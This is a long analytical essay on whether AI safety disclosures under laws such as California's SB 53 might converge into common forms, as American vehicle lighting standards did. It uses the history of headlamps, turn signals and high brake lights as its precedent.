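# Vehicle signalling standards as a precedent for common AI safety disclosures

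## Vehicle signals, AI safety disclosures and the question that links them

A vehicle signal is a light, reflector or sound that shows other people where a vehicle is or what it is about to do. An AI safety disclosure is a document in which a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, describes the severe risks of its models and its measures against them. The two are very different things, but their early histories are similar. Early carmakers and accessory firms fitted largely whatever lamps they liked, and over the twentieth century the choice shrank to a few forms that the law now fixes. Safety disclosures also began as voluntary documents that each company wrote in its own way, and some governments have recently started to require them. Will these documents also converge from many private designs to a few legal ones? The answer depends on what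 made the lamps converge and whether the same forces act on the documents.

### What signals and disclosures are for

Drivers have to understand signals from strangers. The driver behind a braking car has perhaps a second to understand the red light, and knows neither the driver in front nor who built the car. If every maker chose its own colour for brake lights, drivers would have to learn them all. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) argue in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* that such interfaces must work for people with no prior training or shared context, often under time pressure and where a misreading can have serious consequences. They are discussing newer devices, such as the turquoise lamps that shine only while a car is driving itself, but the same requirement applies to brake lights.

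AI safety disclosures work more slowly than vehicle signals. A developer knows far more about its model than outsiders do, and publication is supposed to narrow that gap so that other people can make decisions and hold the company to account. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for mitigations and 15 percent for what the models do once people use them.

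The main disclosures come in three types, and they have different readers.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. A California law, SB 53, calls this a "frontier AI framework". The bill analysis *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists what a large developer must describe in it, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Frameworks are probably most useful to regulators, researchers and journalists who want to compare a company's conduct with its stated rules.

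A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. It has a wider readership, including business customers deciding whether to build on the model. Under SB 53, a system card can also serve as the "transparency report" that a developer must publish when it releases a new frontier model.

Incident reports mostly stay out of public view. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests. The legislature and the governor will get an anonymized, aggregate summary each year from January 2027.

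Unlike a brake light, which signals only to whoever is behind the car, AI disclosures have several audiences with different skills and rights of access.

### Three degrees of convergence

Whether two designs have "converged" depends on how closely one looks, so it helps to separate three degrees.

Shared content means covering the same topics. Cars had shared content once they all had some signal for braking and some signal for turning, whatever its shape. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine AI laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds four obligations common to all nine: write a safety framework, assess the risks, mitigate them, and publish the framework. Two developers could meet all four and still produce documents that readers couldn't compare.

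A shared format means using the same fields and headings. The classic example in lighting is the American sealed-beam headlamp, a standard unit that fitted any make of car. California's AI incident reports are a modest equivalent. They must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. But the California Assembly Committee notes that SB 53 prescribes no particular standard for frameworks and system cards.

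Shared measurement, the most demanding degree, means running the same tests and reporting the results in the same units. One laboratory measures a headlamp's intensity in candelas at set angles, and another can repeat the measurement. *AILuminate* (2025) introduces one candidate for AI, a benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons. The consortium's first objective is an international standard for a set of hazards, and it concedes that more work is necessary. Around the same time, Bommasani and colleagues described the testing of AI models in general as "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what a person can do.

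A forecast can therefore be right about one degree of convergence and wrong about another. "AI disclosures will converge" is already close to true if it means that disclosures will cover the same content, but it is a bold claim if it means that they will use the same measurements.

### How a common form becomes binding

A voluntary standard is a specification that an industry or standards body writes and that firms may adopt or ignore. A regulation has the force of law, although regulators often take its technical content from a voluntary standard.

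Governments check compliance with vehicle rules in two main ways. Countries that apply the United Nations lighting regulations use type approval, in which a public authority approves a design before anyone may sell it. The United States uses self-certification under its federal lamp standard, FMVSS 108. The maker declares that its product complies, and the regulator tests products or orders recalls afterwards.

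Pre-emption occurs when a higher level of government overrides the differing rules of a lower one, as the White House would like Congress to do with state AI laws. It makes rules uniform, but not necessarily strict. Bommasani and colleagues point out that weak federal tobacco rules pre-empted stronger action by the states.

### Who has argued from older technologies to AI

People who write about AI policy often cite precedents. The California report is among the most influential examples, since SB 53 grew out of it. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it in September 2024, when he vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, and the final version came out in June 2025. The report uses history as evidence in a field with little other evidence, and concentrates on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome.

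The argument relies mainly on three cases. The internet's designers wrote its protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's worm compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day, and the weaknesses remained after the scandal because so much already depended on the early design. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while they paid to create public doubt about them. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco and energy cases that disclosure by companies is necessary but insufficient, because somebody independent has to check the claims.

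Three shorter cases, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, show regulation working. Seat belt rules came slowly. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, and as late as 1984 a poll found that 65 percent of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them. The building-code case gets only one paragraph, but it is the closest in the report to a brake light, because strangers rely on a fixed form without thinking. California caps the height of a step at 7.5 inches and sets a minimum depth of 10 inches, and people come to expect steps like that.

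Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge their report's limits. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They note that computing crosses borders, whereas a state can regulate stairs and seat belts within its own, and that people can choose to wear a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. They also think AI is moving far too fast for a debate as long as the one over seat belts.

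These cases support compelling disclosure and letting outsiders verify it reasonably well. They are much weaker evidence on whether the disclosures will become alike. Of the three main cases, only the internet centres on designs converging on a common form. That form included security flaws, so convergence can lock in a bad design as easily as a good one.

The other common comparison is with nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record, some of which also use aviation, pharmaceuticals or finance. Critics object that AI is software, that private firms dominate it and that inspectors would struggle to monitor it. Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy survive the objection because they don't require a very close resemblance. Researchers use it to borrow concepts such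 as deterrence, to warn of approaches that failed and to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. That seems right, but the defence doesn't extend to forecasts, because a prediction that AI disclosures will narrow as vehicle lamps did depends on the two being alike.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds no perfect analogue among them. One of its themes is that non-physical things are far harder to govern than physical ones. This matters for the comparison with vehicle signals because a lamp is an object an inspector can hold, while a safety framework is a text about software.

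Other authors borrow from particular safety regimes:

- Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw on liability rules from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose fuller safety documentation for frontier AI.
- *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points to the car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, and to Britain's 1992 rules for offshore installations, and notes that frontier AI lacks relevant standards.
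- *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes back to Ralph Nader's attack on the car industry and the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of their own vehicle. Standard seat belts now mitigate that harm, but the industry had first to accept that it counted as a safety problem.
- The R Street Institute, in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, takes the lack of a national framework for driverless cars as a warning against a patchwork of AI rules.

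No published study appears to use vehicle lamps as a precedent for AI safety disclosures. The closest is an essay about crash tests, *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023). It describes how American insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. The institute crashed cars and published ratings that ordinary buyers could understand. Carmakers changed their designs in response, and some of the resulting features became the basis for federal regulation. Frazier wants a similar body for AI but admits the comparison is imperfect, because car crashes are immediate, visible and familiar, whereas some AI harms may build up over years and elude even experts. The essay concerns testing, so at best it is a precedent for shared measurement. It leaves open who would make developers write their documents in the same form.

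### What a precedent needs before it can support a prediction

In an argument from precedent, one system (the source) resembles another (the target) in some known respects and has a further feature, so we conclude that the target probably has that feature or will have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why merely counting the resemblances is useless. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might well have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. In Peter Achinstein's deliberately silly example, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but nobody should expect congruent lines to gather in groups because swans of one colour do.

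In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test, which includes two conditions that are useful here. First, the known similarities must be causally connected, in the source (vehicle lamps), to the feature that the argument carries over, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target (AI disclosures). Second, the source's essential properties and causes must not be among the known differences. Under this test, the analogy depends on why the range of lamp designs narrowed and whether that reason exists for AI disclosures, rather than on the fact that both histories start with many voluntary designs.

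The causal condition has a well-known counterexample. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, though he had no causal account to rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the condition too restrictive as a general rule, since a strong correlation is sometimes enough. Franklin could test his inference by experiment, but nobody can rerun the history of vehicle lighting, and one history is not enough to establish a correlation, so the argument from lamps has to rest on causes. Hatz reports the same two worries from the nuclear literature, where scholars complain of having a single case and no way to see what would have happened otherwise.

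Five possible causes are worth testing, first against the lamps and then against AI:

- A shared audience. Everybody on the road has to read the same signals, so an unusual design confuses people even when it is good in itself. The counterpart in AI would be a body of readers who need to compare developers and lose something when they cannot.
- Gains from common parts. A supplier can make one lamp for many cars, and a garage can stock one replacement. Documents have no spare parts, though a developer might save money by writing one report that satisfies several governments.
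- Outcome evidence. Regulators can require a device with some confidence if they can count the crashes or deaths it prevents, as with the estimate of more than 8,900 lives a year that Bommasani and colleagues quote for seat belts. A better system card would have to show its worth in some other way, at least while the catastrophes it concerns have not happened.
- Legal authority. Some public body must have the power to keep a non-compliant product off the market, over a territory large enough that makers cannot simply ignore it.
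- Cheap measurement. A rule about brightness is easy to enforce because a laboratory can test a lamp quickly and get a number that the manufacturer will find hard to dispute. A rule about dangerous capabilities needs a test of comparable quality, or the regulator is left checking that the developer has filled in the form.

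## How headlamps and turn signals narrowed to two sets of rules

Early motorists complained that headlamps lit too little of the road and dazzled oncoming drivers. There were no federal rules for cars, so the states legislated one by one. Massachusetts had a headlight law in 1915, and several other states had their own by the end of that year. The state laws soon contradicted one another. Drivers apparently got tickets just for crossing a state line, carmakers struggled to sell one standard car across the country, and some lamp parts existed only to satisfy a single state's law. Dubuque's *The Sealed-beam Headlight and North American Citroëns* pieces this history together from old newspapers to explain why French cars in the United States had American headlamps.

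### The vote for one lamp

Engineers tried to solve this problem almost immediately. By about 1915, the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which writes technical standards for the car industry, and the National Safety Council were both working on headlamps. According to Dubuque, no such effort had broad national success until the 1930s.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) tried next. It dates from 1933 and works to make licensing, traffic laws and similar matters uniform. It held periodic meetings on headlamps with regulators from each state, carmakers, lamp makers, safety organisations, SAE and Canadian officials. Who attended probably explains much of the outcome. SAE alone could only publish a specification and hope others adopted it, but these meetings brought together the officials who could refuse a lamp and the companies that would have to make it.

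In 1939 AAMVA voted to make a 7-inch round sealed beam the national standard headlamp. A sealed beam combines a lens, a reflector and one or two filaments in a single closed glass unit. Nobody can service it, so when a filament burns out the owner replaces the whole unit. General Electric usually gets the credit for inventing it, though other lamp makers contributed. The design limited glare, it was cheap, and the same unit fitted any car in America.

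The federal government could not have imposed this lamp in 1940. Congress created the power to set national vehicle safety standards in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, and the first standards appeared on 30 January 1967, as the Second Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Tofany* (1969) records. Popular histories often say that the government did impose the lamp. Junkyard Mob's *Early Headlights*, for example, describes a federal rule of 1940 that required two 7-inch sealed beams on every new car.

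Dubuque looked for laws that followed directly from the 1939 vote and found none. The lamp spread through what Dubuque calls a "murky industry-wide consensus", and some states wrote it into law over the next several years. Road & Track's *Guiding Light* (2022) also describes an agreement among carmakers to use the lamp. Through some mix of agreement and state pressure, all new American cars reportedly had it by the 1940 model year.

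Later events fit this version better than the federal one. In 1957 AAMVA helped win approval for a second arrangement, with four smaller sealed beams of 5¾ inches. A few states were slow to accept it, so for one model year carmakers had to have two front ends ready for the same car. A federal rule would have applied in every state at once.

Canada had no law requiring sealed beams, but its cars got them in 1940 too, because American manufacturers sold nearly identical vehicles on both sides of the border. Citroën, free to choose its lighting in Canada, first sold the DS there with American lighting because that was convenient, switched to European lighting by 1968, and went back to American lighting in 1971, apparently to keep its North American cars the same.

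### How SAE's standards became federal law

The first federal lamp standard, FMVSS 108, mostly adopted existing industry practice. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2007), a later rewrite of the standard by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in charge of it, says the original drew on industry consensus standards, particularly SAE's. The original allowed two headlamp systems, a pair of 7-inch round sealed beams or four 5¾-inch ones, which AAMVA had backed in 1939 and 1957. A carmaker that wanted a different system now had to get the federal standard changed instead of trying to win over the states one at a time.

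The drafters relied on incorporation by reference, in which the federal text names a private document and its date instead of setting out a requirement in full. That version of the document then has the force of law. This saves a regulator a lot of work, because the industry's engineers have already done the drafting. The drawback is that when the engineers revise their document, the law still cites the old version.

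In 1975, a lamp company called Cal Light wanted to sell a rectangular sealed beam for motorcycles. FMVSS 108 still cited an SAE standard from April 1964, which SAE had revised in December 1971, and the company blamed "federal inaction" for the outdated reference. The agency replied in Dyson (1975), *FMVSS Interpretation*, that the newer version wouldn't help because it didn't list that lamp either. Cal Light would need both a new reference and a change to the federal text. Dyson enclosed instructions for filing a petition.

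By the 2000s the standard cited about 35 SAE documents in nearly 100 places. Companies told NHTSA they had trouble getting some of the old versions they were legally required to follow, because SAE no longer made them readily available. Others apparently mistook the newest SAE version for the legally binding one. NHTSA had also interpreted the standard in letters written over the decades to answer individual questions. It therefore copied most of the SAE requirements into the federal text, effective September 2008, without changing their substance. It also addressed two significant contradictions between the standard and the documents it cited.

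### Which state rules survived

A federal standard makes lamps uniform only if the states can't add to it. The 1966 Act says that where a federal standard is in force, no state may have a standard for the same aspect of performance "which is not identical to the Federal standard". States may adopt identical rules, which lets them keep checking a car for as long as it is in use.

The phrase "same aspect of performance" left states more room to set their own rules than carmakers expected. For 1969, Chrysler offered some Dodge buyers an extra headlamp, the Super Lite, whose controlled rectangular beam reached further than the ordinary low beam. Officials in Vermont and New York tested it and objected to its glare on hilly, winding two-lane roads. They also objected to its bluish glow, which sometimes seemed to flash, because both states reserved blue lights for emergency vehicles. Chrysler sued,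 arguing that Congress had wanted one set of rules for the whole country.

The Second Circuit sided with the states. It held that Congress's main purpose was to reduce accidents. Because federal law did not require approval before sale, a broad reading of pre-emption would let new devices onto the road unchecked for months. FMVSS 108 dealt with extra lamps only by forbidding any that impaired the required ones, so the states could regulate the Super Lite's glare. The federal agency had told Chrysler much the same before the model went on sale.

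NHTSA was firm with states whose lighting rules conflicted with FMVSS 108 where the standard applied. In one letter it said federal law displaced a California lighting requirement, and called a contrary opinion from the state's attorney general erroneous. In another, it warned Oregon that anyone who relied on a state statute to justify non-conforming lamps could face penalties of up to $800,000. It also confirmed in that letter that Oregon could still write its own rules for fog lamps, because FMVSS 108 didn't cover them.

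### What it cost to fix the form

American cars had sealed-beam headlamps from 1940, and for about fifteen years before 1983 federal law allowed no other kind. NHTSA later wrote that the standard had rigidly specified their dimensions.

Internal improvements to the American sealed beam in 1955 gave it 15 percent more wattage on low beam, 25 percent more on high beam, and better shielding against glare. But Dubuque, an enthusiast for European cars, argues that European headlamps were superior by the 1950s and 1960s because they lit the road better and dazzled less. Dubuque gives no crash figures. The inconvenience to carmakers is easier to document. Citroën shipped most of the DS cars it built for America from France with special housings and no headlamps, then fitted American sealed beams after the cars arrived.

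Any new kind of headlamp needed an amendment, which usually meant a company had to petition for it. The best record of how this worked is the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1975). General Motors had been developing rectangular headlamps, and in late 1972 it asked the agency to permit them. It wanted the freedom to style its cars differently, and had even suggested that the agency drop all rules on dimensions.

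NHTSA agreed with part of this. It had no evidence that round lamps were better than rectangular ones of equal output. European makers had used rectangular lamps widely for ten years, and some had to redesign the fronts of their cars for the American market. But the agency would not remove all limits on dimensions, because it thought drivers might not find replacements if lamps came in many shapes and sizes. It proposed a single rectangular size, about 6½ by 4 inches, as General Motors had requested.

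The final rule allowed the option only from January 1974 to September 1976. In the meantime, NHTSA expected the world's car industry to agree, "if possible", on one set of dimensions. A company that used the new lamps before then did so at its own risk. The agency also said it would not accept petitions for other sizes during the trial.

Chrysler objected to nearly all of it. The company doubted that more shapes would make replacements hard to find. It pointed out that the 1966 Act called for performance standards and that Congress had not wanted the government involved in design. It also complained that General Motors could start production at once, while Chrysler would be two to four model years behind.

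The Sixth Circuit upheld the rule, though it conceded that allowing only one size was "in a sense a design restriction" and that there was "room for doubt". It reasoned that small shops would stock only the popular types if sizes multiplied, and that drivers tend to keep driving with one headlamp out, whereas most other dangerous failures make them stop. On this view, a lamp's replaceability is part of its performance. The court had some sympathy for Chrysler's competitive position, but noted that only General Motors had brought the agency a concrete proposal.

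The argument about spare parts is sound, but it can justify almost any existing form, because a shape that every shop stocks will always be easier to replace than a better one that nobody stocks yet.

There were hopes for a world agreement, but in 1975 NHTSA was already proposing to let the four-lamp rectangular systems continue indefinitely, according to its *Interpretation File Search*. Halogen lamps came next, still in sealed units. *Halogen Sealed Beam Headlamps* (1979) describes then-recent amendments that had opened the market to them.

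The main change came in 1983, when the standard first allowed unsealed headlamps with a bulb that the owner could replace. Someone writing to Frank Berndt, the agency's chief counsel, noted that year that only one replaceable bulb was legal and called it the "Ford bulb". Sealed beams by then came in six standard sizes. Berndt confirmed that cars with four headlamps could not yet use the new type. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (1985) amended the standard to allow it.

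Carmakers adopted the new lamps quickly once the rule allowed them. The Autopian's *All cars in the U.S. used to have round sealed beam headlights* credits Ford's Lincoln brand with starting the move to plastic lamps shaped to fit the body, and says practically every other maker was eager to follow. This suggests the old rule had restricted carmakers considerably, at least in styling.

NHTSA (1995) eventually admitted that having to petition for an amendment for each new light source was "costly and time-consuming for both industry and government". It decided to keep the specifications of replaceable bulbs in a public file outside the standard, and to regulate only whether bulbs of the same type were interchangeable. This dropped much of the old system but kept the part that helped stranded drivers. Other changes were still slow. The German supplier Bosch had to petition for permission to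 sell certain headlamps with replaceable lenses, so that an owner with a cracked lens wouldn't have to buy a new reflector too. A year after first asking for comments, NHTSA (1994) was still at the proposal stage.

### The long wait for adaptive beams

High beams show more of the road than low beams but dazzle other drivers. An adaptive driving beam uses sensors to find other vehicles and dims only the part of the light that would hit them.

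Europe has allowed adaptive beams since 2006, according to SEMA's *NHTSA Issues Final Rule Allowing Adaptive Driving Beam Headlights* (2022). American law recognised upper and lower beams but had no category for a changing mixture of the two. Toyota petitioned for an amendment in 2013. NHTSA proposed one in 2018, Congress used the 2021 infrastructure law to order the agency to finish it, and NHTSA issued the final rule in February 2022. On the same day, it denied requests from Volkswagen and BMW for temporary exemptions because there was now a rule to comply with.

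NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2022) rejected the public-road driving test in the UN regulations because its criteria weren't objective enough. It followed SAE's recommended practice in many respects but added real curves and lamps from actual vehicles. Carmakers and suppliers had complained that each difference would force them to build hardware just for the American market, and the agency partly accommodated them.

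The rule didn't go far enough for the industry. Twelve petitions asked NHTSA to reconsider, from four carmakers, several lamp suppliers, SAE's lighting group and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, among others. Several wanted the rule brought closer to SAE's practice or the UN regulations. NHTSA denied all twelve in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024). In September 2026, TechSpot's *US drivers are finally getting the adaptive headlights Europe has had* reported the technology's arrival in America as news.

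A week later the agency said it would revise its lighting rules more broadly. Reuters' *US agency to rewrite rules to address vehicle headlight glare* (2026) reports that the two aims are to reduce glare and make room for newer technology. Glare was also the main complaint behind the first state laws in 1915.

### Why two systems remain

The American and UN systems differ in what they specify and in who checks compliance. For decades, the American standard specified the lamp itself, down to its diameter. The UN regulations specified the lamp's performance, with limits on beam shape, intensity at set points and glare for oncoming drivers, and left the hardware to the maker. The first difference has shrunk since 1983, when the United States began moving toward the UN approach.

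The two systems still check compliance differently. Under UN type approval, an official examiner can use some judgment in a test, such as when assessing how a headlamp behaves on an ordinary road at night. American self-certification leaves the maker to judge its own product, and the agency may check it later, so the test must give the same result whoever runs it. The 1966 Act therefore requires every standard to "be stated in objective terms". For this reason, NHTSA could not use a road test that suits European authorities, even though both wanted the same thing from the lamp.

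There was plenty of goodwill. In *History of Automotive Lighting in Europe*, Maurer (1980) explained how the two regions had come to differ and pleaded for harmonisation, which was "just now getting underway". More than forty years later, the petitioners on adaptive beams were asking for the same thing.

### Red or amber

Rear turn signals are a good test of whether evidence can bring the two systems together, because the rules don't conflict. UN regulations require amber, while FMVSS 108 allows red or amber. A carmaker can satisfy both by fitting amber everywhere, so the United States could adopt the UN rule without making any car with amber signals illegal.

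Some evidence already favoured amber. Laboratory studies from 1968 to 1977 found that people reacted faster when rear lamps were separate and differed in colour. In a driving simulation from the 1990s, people responded to a brake light about 20 percent faster when the turn signal beside it was amber. Crash data mostly favoured amber too. Sullivan and Flannagan (2008) estimated in *The Influence of Rear Turn Signal Characteristics on Crash Risk* that amber signals reduced the relevant crashes by 22 percent. A smaller Canadian study of insurance claims found no significant difference.

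Such comparisons are weak because cars with amber signals may differ from cars with red ones in other ways, including who drives them. Allen (2009) avoided this problem in *The Effectiveness of Amber Rear Turn Signals for Reducing Rear Impacts*, a study for NHTSA, by comparing models with themselves. Allen found 26 models that had changed signal colour between 1981 and 2005, with 33 changes in all because some had switched back and forth. For each change, the study used up to two model years before it and two after.

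Allen used police reports from 14 states to count crashes in which one passenger vehicle ran into the back of another that was turning, merging, changing lanes or parking, when a careful driver would be signalling. The study then compared how often each group of cars was hit from behind with how often it hit the car in front. The second number is a rough measure of how much each group was on the road, because the colour of a car's rear signals can't affect how often it hits another car.

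The cleanest comparison kept only the 11 changes in which the car's body and rear lamp housings otherwise stayed the same:

| Signal colour | Hit another car | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7,061 | 7,219 | 1.022 |
| Amber | 6,848 | 6,629 | 0.968 |

Dividing 0.968 by 1.022 gives 0.947, so cars with amber signals were hit 5.3 percent less often than expected from the figures for red signals. The result is statistically significant, and Allen is reasonably confident that the true effect is at least 1.5 percent. In a broader pool of 23 changes, the reduction was 5.4 percent. Amber did better in 24 of all 33 changes.

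The study has limits. Nobody recorded whether the drivers were signalling, and drivers who don't signal get no benefit from either colour, which lowers the estimate. The data include few light trucks and only one western state, and they predate the spread of LED lamps. When Allen treated the 11 changes as 11 separate results, their average was 4.9 percent and no longer significant. Still, the design is much better than what came before, and Allen found no research supporting red.

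Allen's report led to no change. The Drive's *Just under half of all new cars have amber rear turn signals* counted 121 models with amber among 249 on the American market, or about 48 percent. The Ford F-150 pickup had red signals on the base versions and amber on expensive ones. TRB's *Red or amber turn signals?* notes that in 2019, ten years after Allen's report, NHTSA was evaluating a draft procedure for confirming that a lamp is amber.

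The evidence did not change the rule. The trade publication Driving Vision News reported that NHTSA had long objected that amber brought no safety benefit and that requiring it would restrict styling too much. Allen's study undermined the first objection. The second doesn't depend on crash data, although it was an odd objection from a government that had once prescribed the diameter of every headlamp.

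Amber turn signals prevent fewer crashes in total than the high brake light, which is compulsory. The high brake light prevents about 4.3 percent of rear impacts of all kinds in the long run, while Allen's 5.3 percent for amber signals applies only to rear impacts in which the car in front was turning or making a similar manoeuvre.

The most important reason may be that no company needed a ban on red turn signals. General Motors and Toyota petitioned because the standard kept their products off the road, but a carmaker that prefers amber can already fit it. Only drivers who avoided a collision would gain from the ban, and they don't petition for it because they never know the collision was coming.

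### What narrowed the designs and what stopped them

Headlamp rules converged mainly because of two of the five possible causes. The first was the shared audience, since glare harms strangers and complaints about it led to the state laws. This was enough to make every headlamp do the same job, but it didn't require them all to have the same design. The UN regulations, for example, controlled glare without prescribing any particular hardware.

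The single physical form is due more to demand for common parts. Carmakers wanted to build one car for every state, and drivers wanted replacements that any garage would stock. When the agency defended its rule on dimensions in the 1970s, it gave spare parts as the reason.

Before 1967 no public body could require one lamp nationwide, but dozens of states could each create problems for a carmaker, so the industry had a strong reason to agree on a standard with all of them. Federal law then made the agreed standard mandatory. This guaranteed uniform rules across the states, but each improvement had to wait for an amendment.

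Measurement helped indirectly, because a rule about beams depends on a good test. Evidence about outcomes had little influence. In 1973 NHTSA had no evidence that one headlamp shape was better than another, and in 2022 it said that it couldn't practicably quantify the benefits of adaptive beams. It had good evidence on turn signals but didn't change the rule.

These same causes have little force between countries. American drivers almost never encounter a car sold in Germany, so the difference between the two systems doesn't confuse them, and a garage in Ohio has no reason to stock parts for cars in Lyon. Carmakers that sell in both markets bear the cost, and they have been able to afford it. They pay for a second set of hardware or choose a design that both systems accept, such as the amber signal. AAMVA could get a national lamp because its members were the officials who enforced the state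 laws. In 1973 NHTSA could only invite the world's carmakers to agree on a rectangular headlamp, and no foreign regulator was bound to accept their choice.

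## How the high brake light and reflective truck markings became compulsory

Crash evidence mattered much more in two American lighting rules than it did for headlamps, which it did little to shape, or for amber turn signals, which American regulators didn't require despite the evidence. NHTSA made a third brake light compulsory on cars after trials in which the lamp roughly halved the collisions it could affect. It required reflective markings on large trailers after a trial in which the markings had a smaller effect. The agency organised most of this research itself, so it didn't have to wait for a company with a product to sell.

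### Taxis with a third brake light

The high brake light, officially the centre high-mounted stop lamp, sits on the car's centre line above the ordinary brake lights and comes on with them. It is meant to prevent rear-end crashes, which *Enhanced Rear Lighting And Signaling Systems* (Lee, Wierwille and Klauer, 2002) put at about 29 percent of all crashes. The lamp is close to where a following driver usually looks, and because it stands apart from the other rear lamps, drivers are less likely to mistake it for a turn signal or a tail lamp.

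The first large trial used a different device, an amber light that pulsed according to how hard the driver was braking. The psychologist Voevodsky fitted it to San Francisco taxis. According to Jalopnik's *Thank A Psychologist For Your Third Brake Light*, 343 taxis were randomly assigned to get the light and 160 went without it. *Rear-End Collisions Reduced* (1974) reports that the taxis with the light had 60.6 percent fewer rear-end collisions per mile.

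NHTSA ran its own trials in the second half of the 1970s. TR News' *Rear Guard* (1989) describes the first, which tested four arrangements of rear lights on 2,100 taxis around Washington. The control group kept its original lights, and a second group added a single high lamp in the centre. A third had two high lamps that worked as both brake lights and turn signals, and the last had low lamps with the running lights separated from the other signals. The control taxis matched the others in make and model and had similar drivers.

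Drivers reported all their crashes and said whether they had been braking when another vehicle hit them from behind. The researchers counted a rear impact as "relevant" only if the driver had been braking, since a brake light can't help otherwise. About two-thirds of rear impacts were relevant. Taxis with the single high lamp had 54 percent fewer relevant impacts per million miles than the control group, according to Kahane (1989), in *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data*.

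Taxi drivers are not typical motorists, so NHTSA repeated the trial with 5,400 telephone company cars, half of them with the lamp. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981) reports that the cars with the lamp had 53 percent fewer rear-end collisions over twelve months and 55 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran a separate trial on New York taxis, and *A field test of two single center, high mounted brake light systems* (Rausch, Wong and Kirkpatrick, 1981) reports that taxis with the lamp again had about half as many rear-end collisions as the control group. NHTSA also tried lamps that flashed to show how hard a car was slowing, but they did no better than steady ones.

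NHTSA issued the rule in October 1983, as an amendment to FMVSS 108, for cars built from September 1985. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, write that the three trials especially encouraged the agency to act. The trials also helped settle the lamp's form, because they had tested a single steady light in the centre and found no benefit from flashing.

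Federal law required the high brake light before most new cars had it, whereas the sealed-beam headlamp was on every new American car long before the law required it. Practically every car had the high brake light by model year 1986, and Cadillac and a few other models had it a year earlier. Drivers seem to have liked it, since by the middle of 1986 companies had made or imported about four million kits for adding the lamp to older cars.

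### Why the benefit shrank

NHTSA published the rule together with a plan for evaluating it, and then carried out the plan. The measured benefit shrank steadily. The table shows the reduction in rear impacts of all kinds, so the trials' figures of just over 50 percent for relevant crashes appear as about 35 percent.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Kahane and Hertz's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trials, 1976–79 | 34–36% | – |
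| 1986 | 15% (summer only) | 5.1% |
| 1987 | 11.3% | 8.5% |
| 1988 | – | 7.2% |
| 1989–95 | – | 4.3% |

Kahane and Hertz used police records from eight states, which covered about 300,000 rear impacts a year. They compared cars from model years 1986 to 1989, which had the high brake light, with cars from 1982 to 1985, most of which did not. For each group, they calculated the ratio of rear impacts to other crashes, much as Allen later did for turn signals.

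The main difficulty was that rear impacts make up a larger share of a newer car's crashes, whatever lamps it has. One probable reason is that older cars pass to younger and more aggressive drivers, who have more of the other kinds of crash. In Florida's records for 1987, cars from 1986 seemed to have 7 percent fewer rear impacts than cars from 1985, but 20 percent more than cars from 1980. Kahane and Hertz estimated this age effect for each state and removed it. As a check, they applied the same method to neighbouring model years in which the lamps had not changed. They found a false effect that averaged only about 0.2 percent, in the direction that would make the lamp look worse.

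Some of the decline in the table is a correction of earlier estimates. The figure for summer 1986 came from a small sample. The first estimate for 1987 overstated the lamp's benefit because it assumed that the age effect was equally strong every year, when it is weak in nearly new cars. The trials also relied on drivers' own reports, while the later studies used police records. Kahane and Hertz doubt that such differences explain the whole decline. Their own figures use one method throughout and still fall by half between 1987 and 1989.

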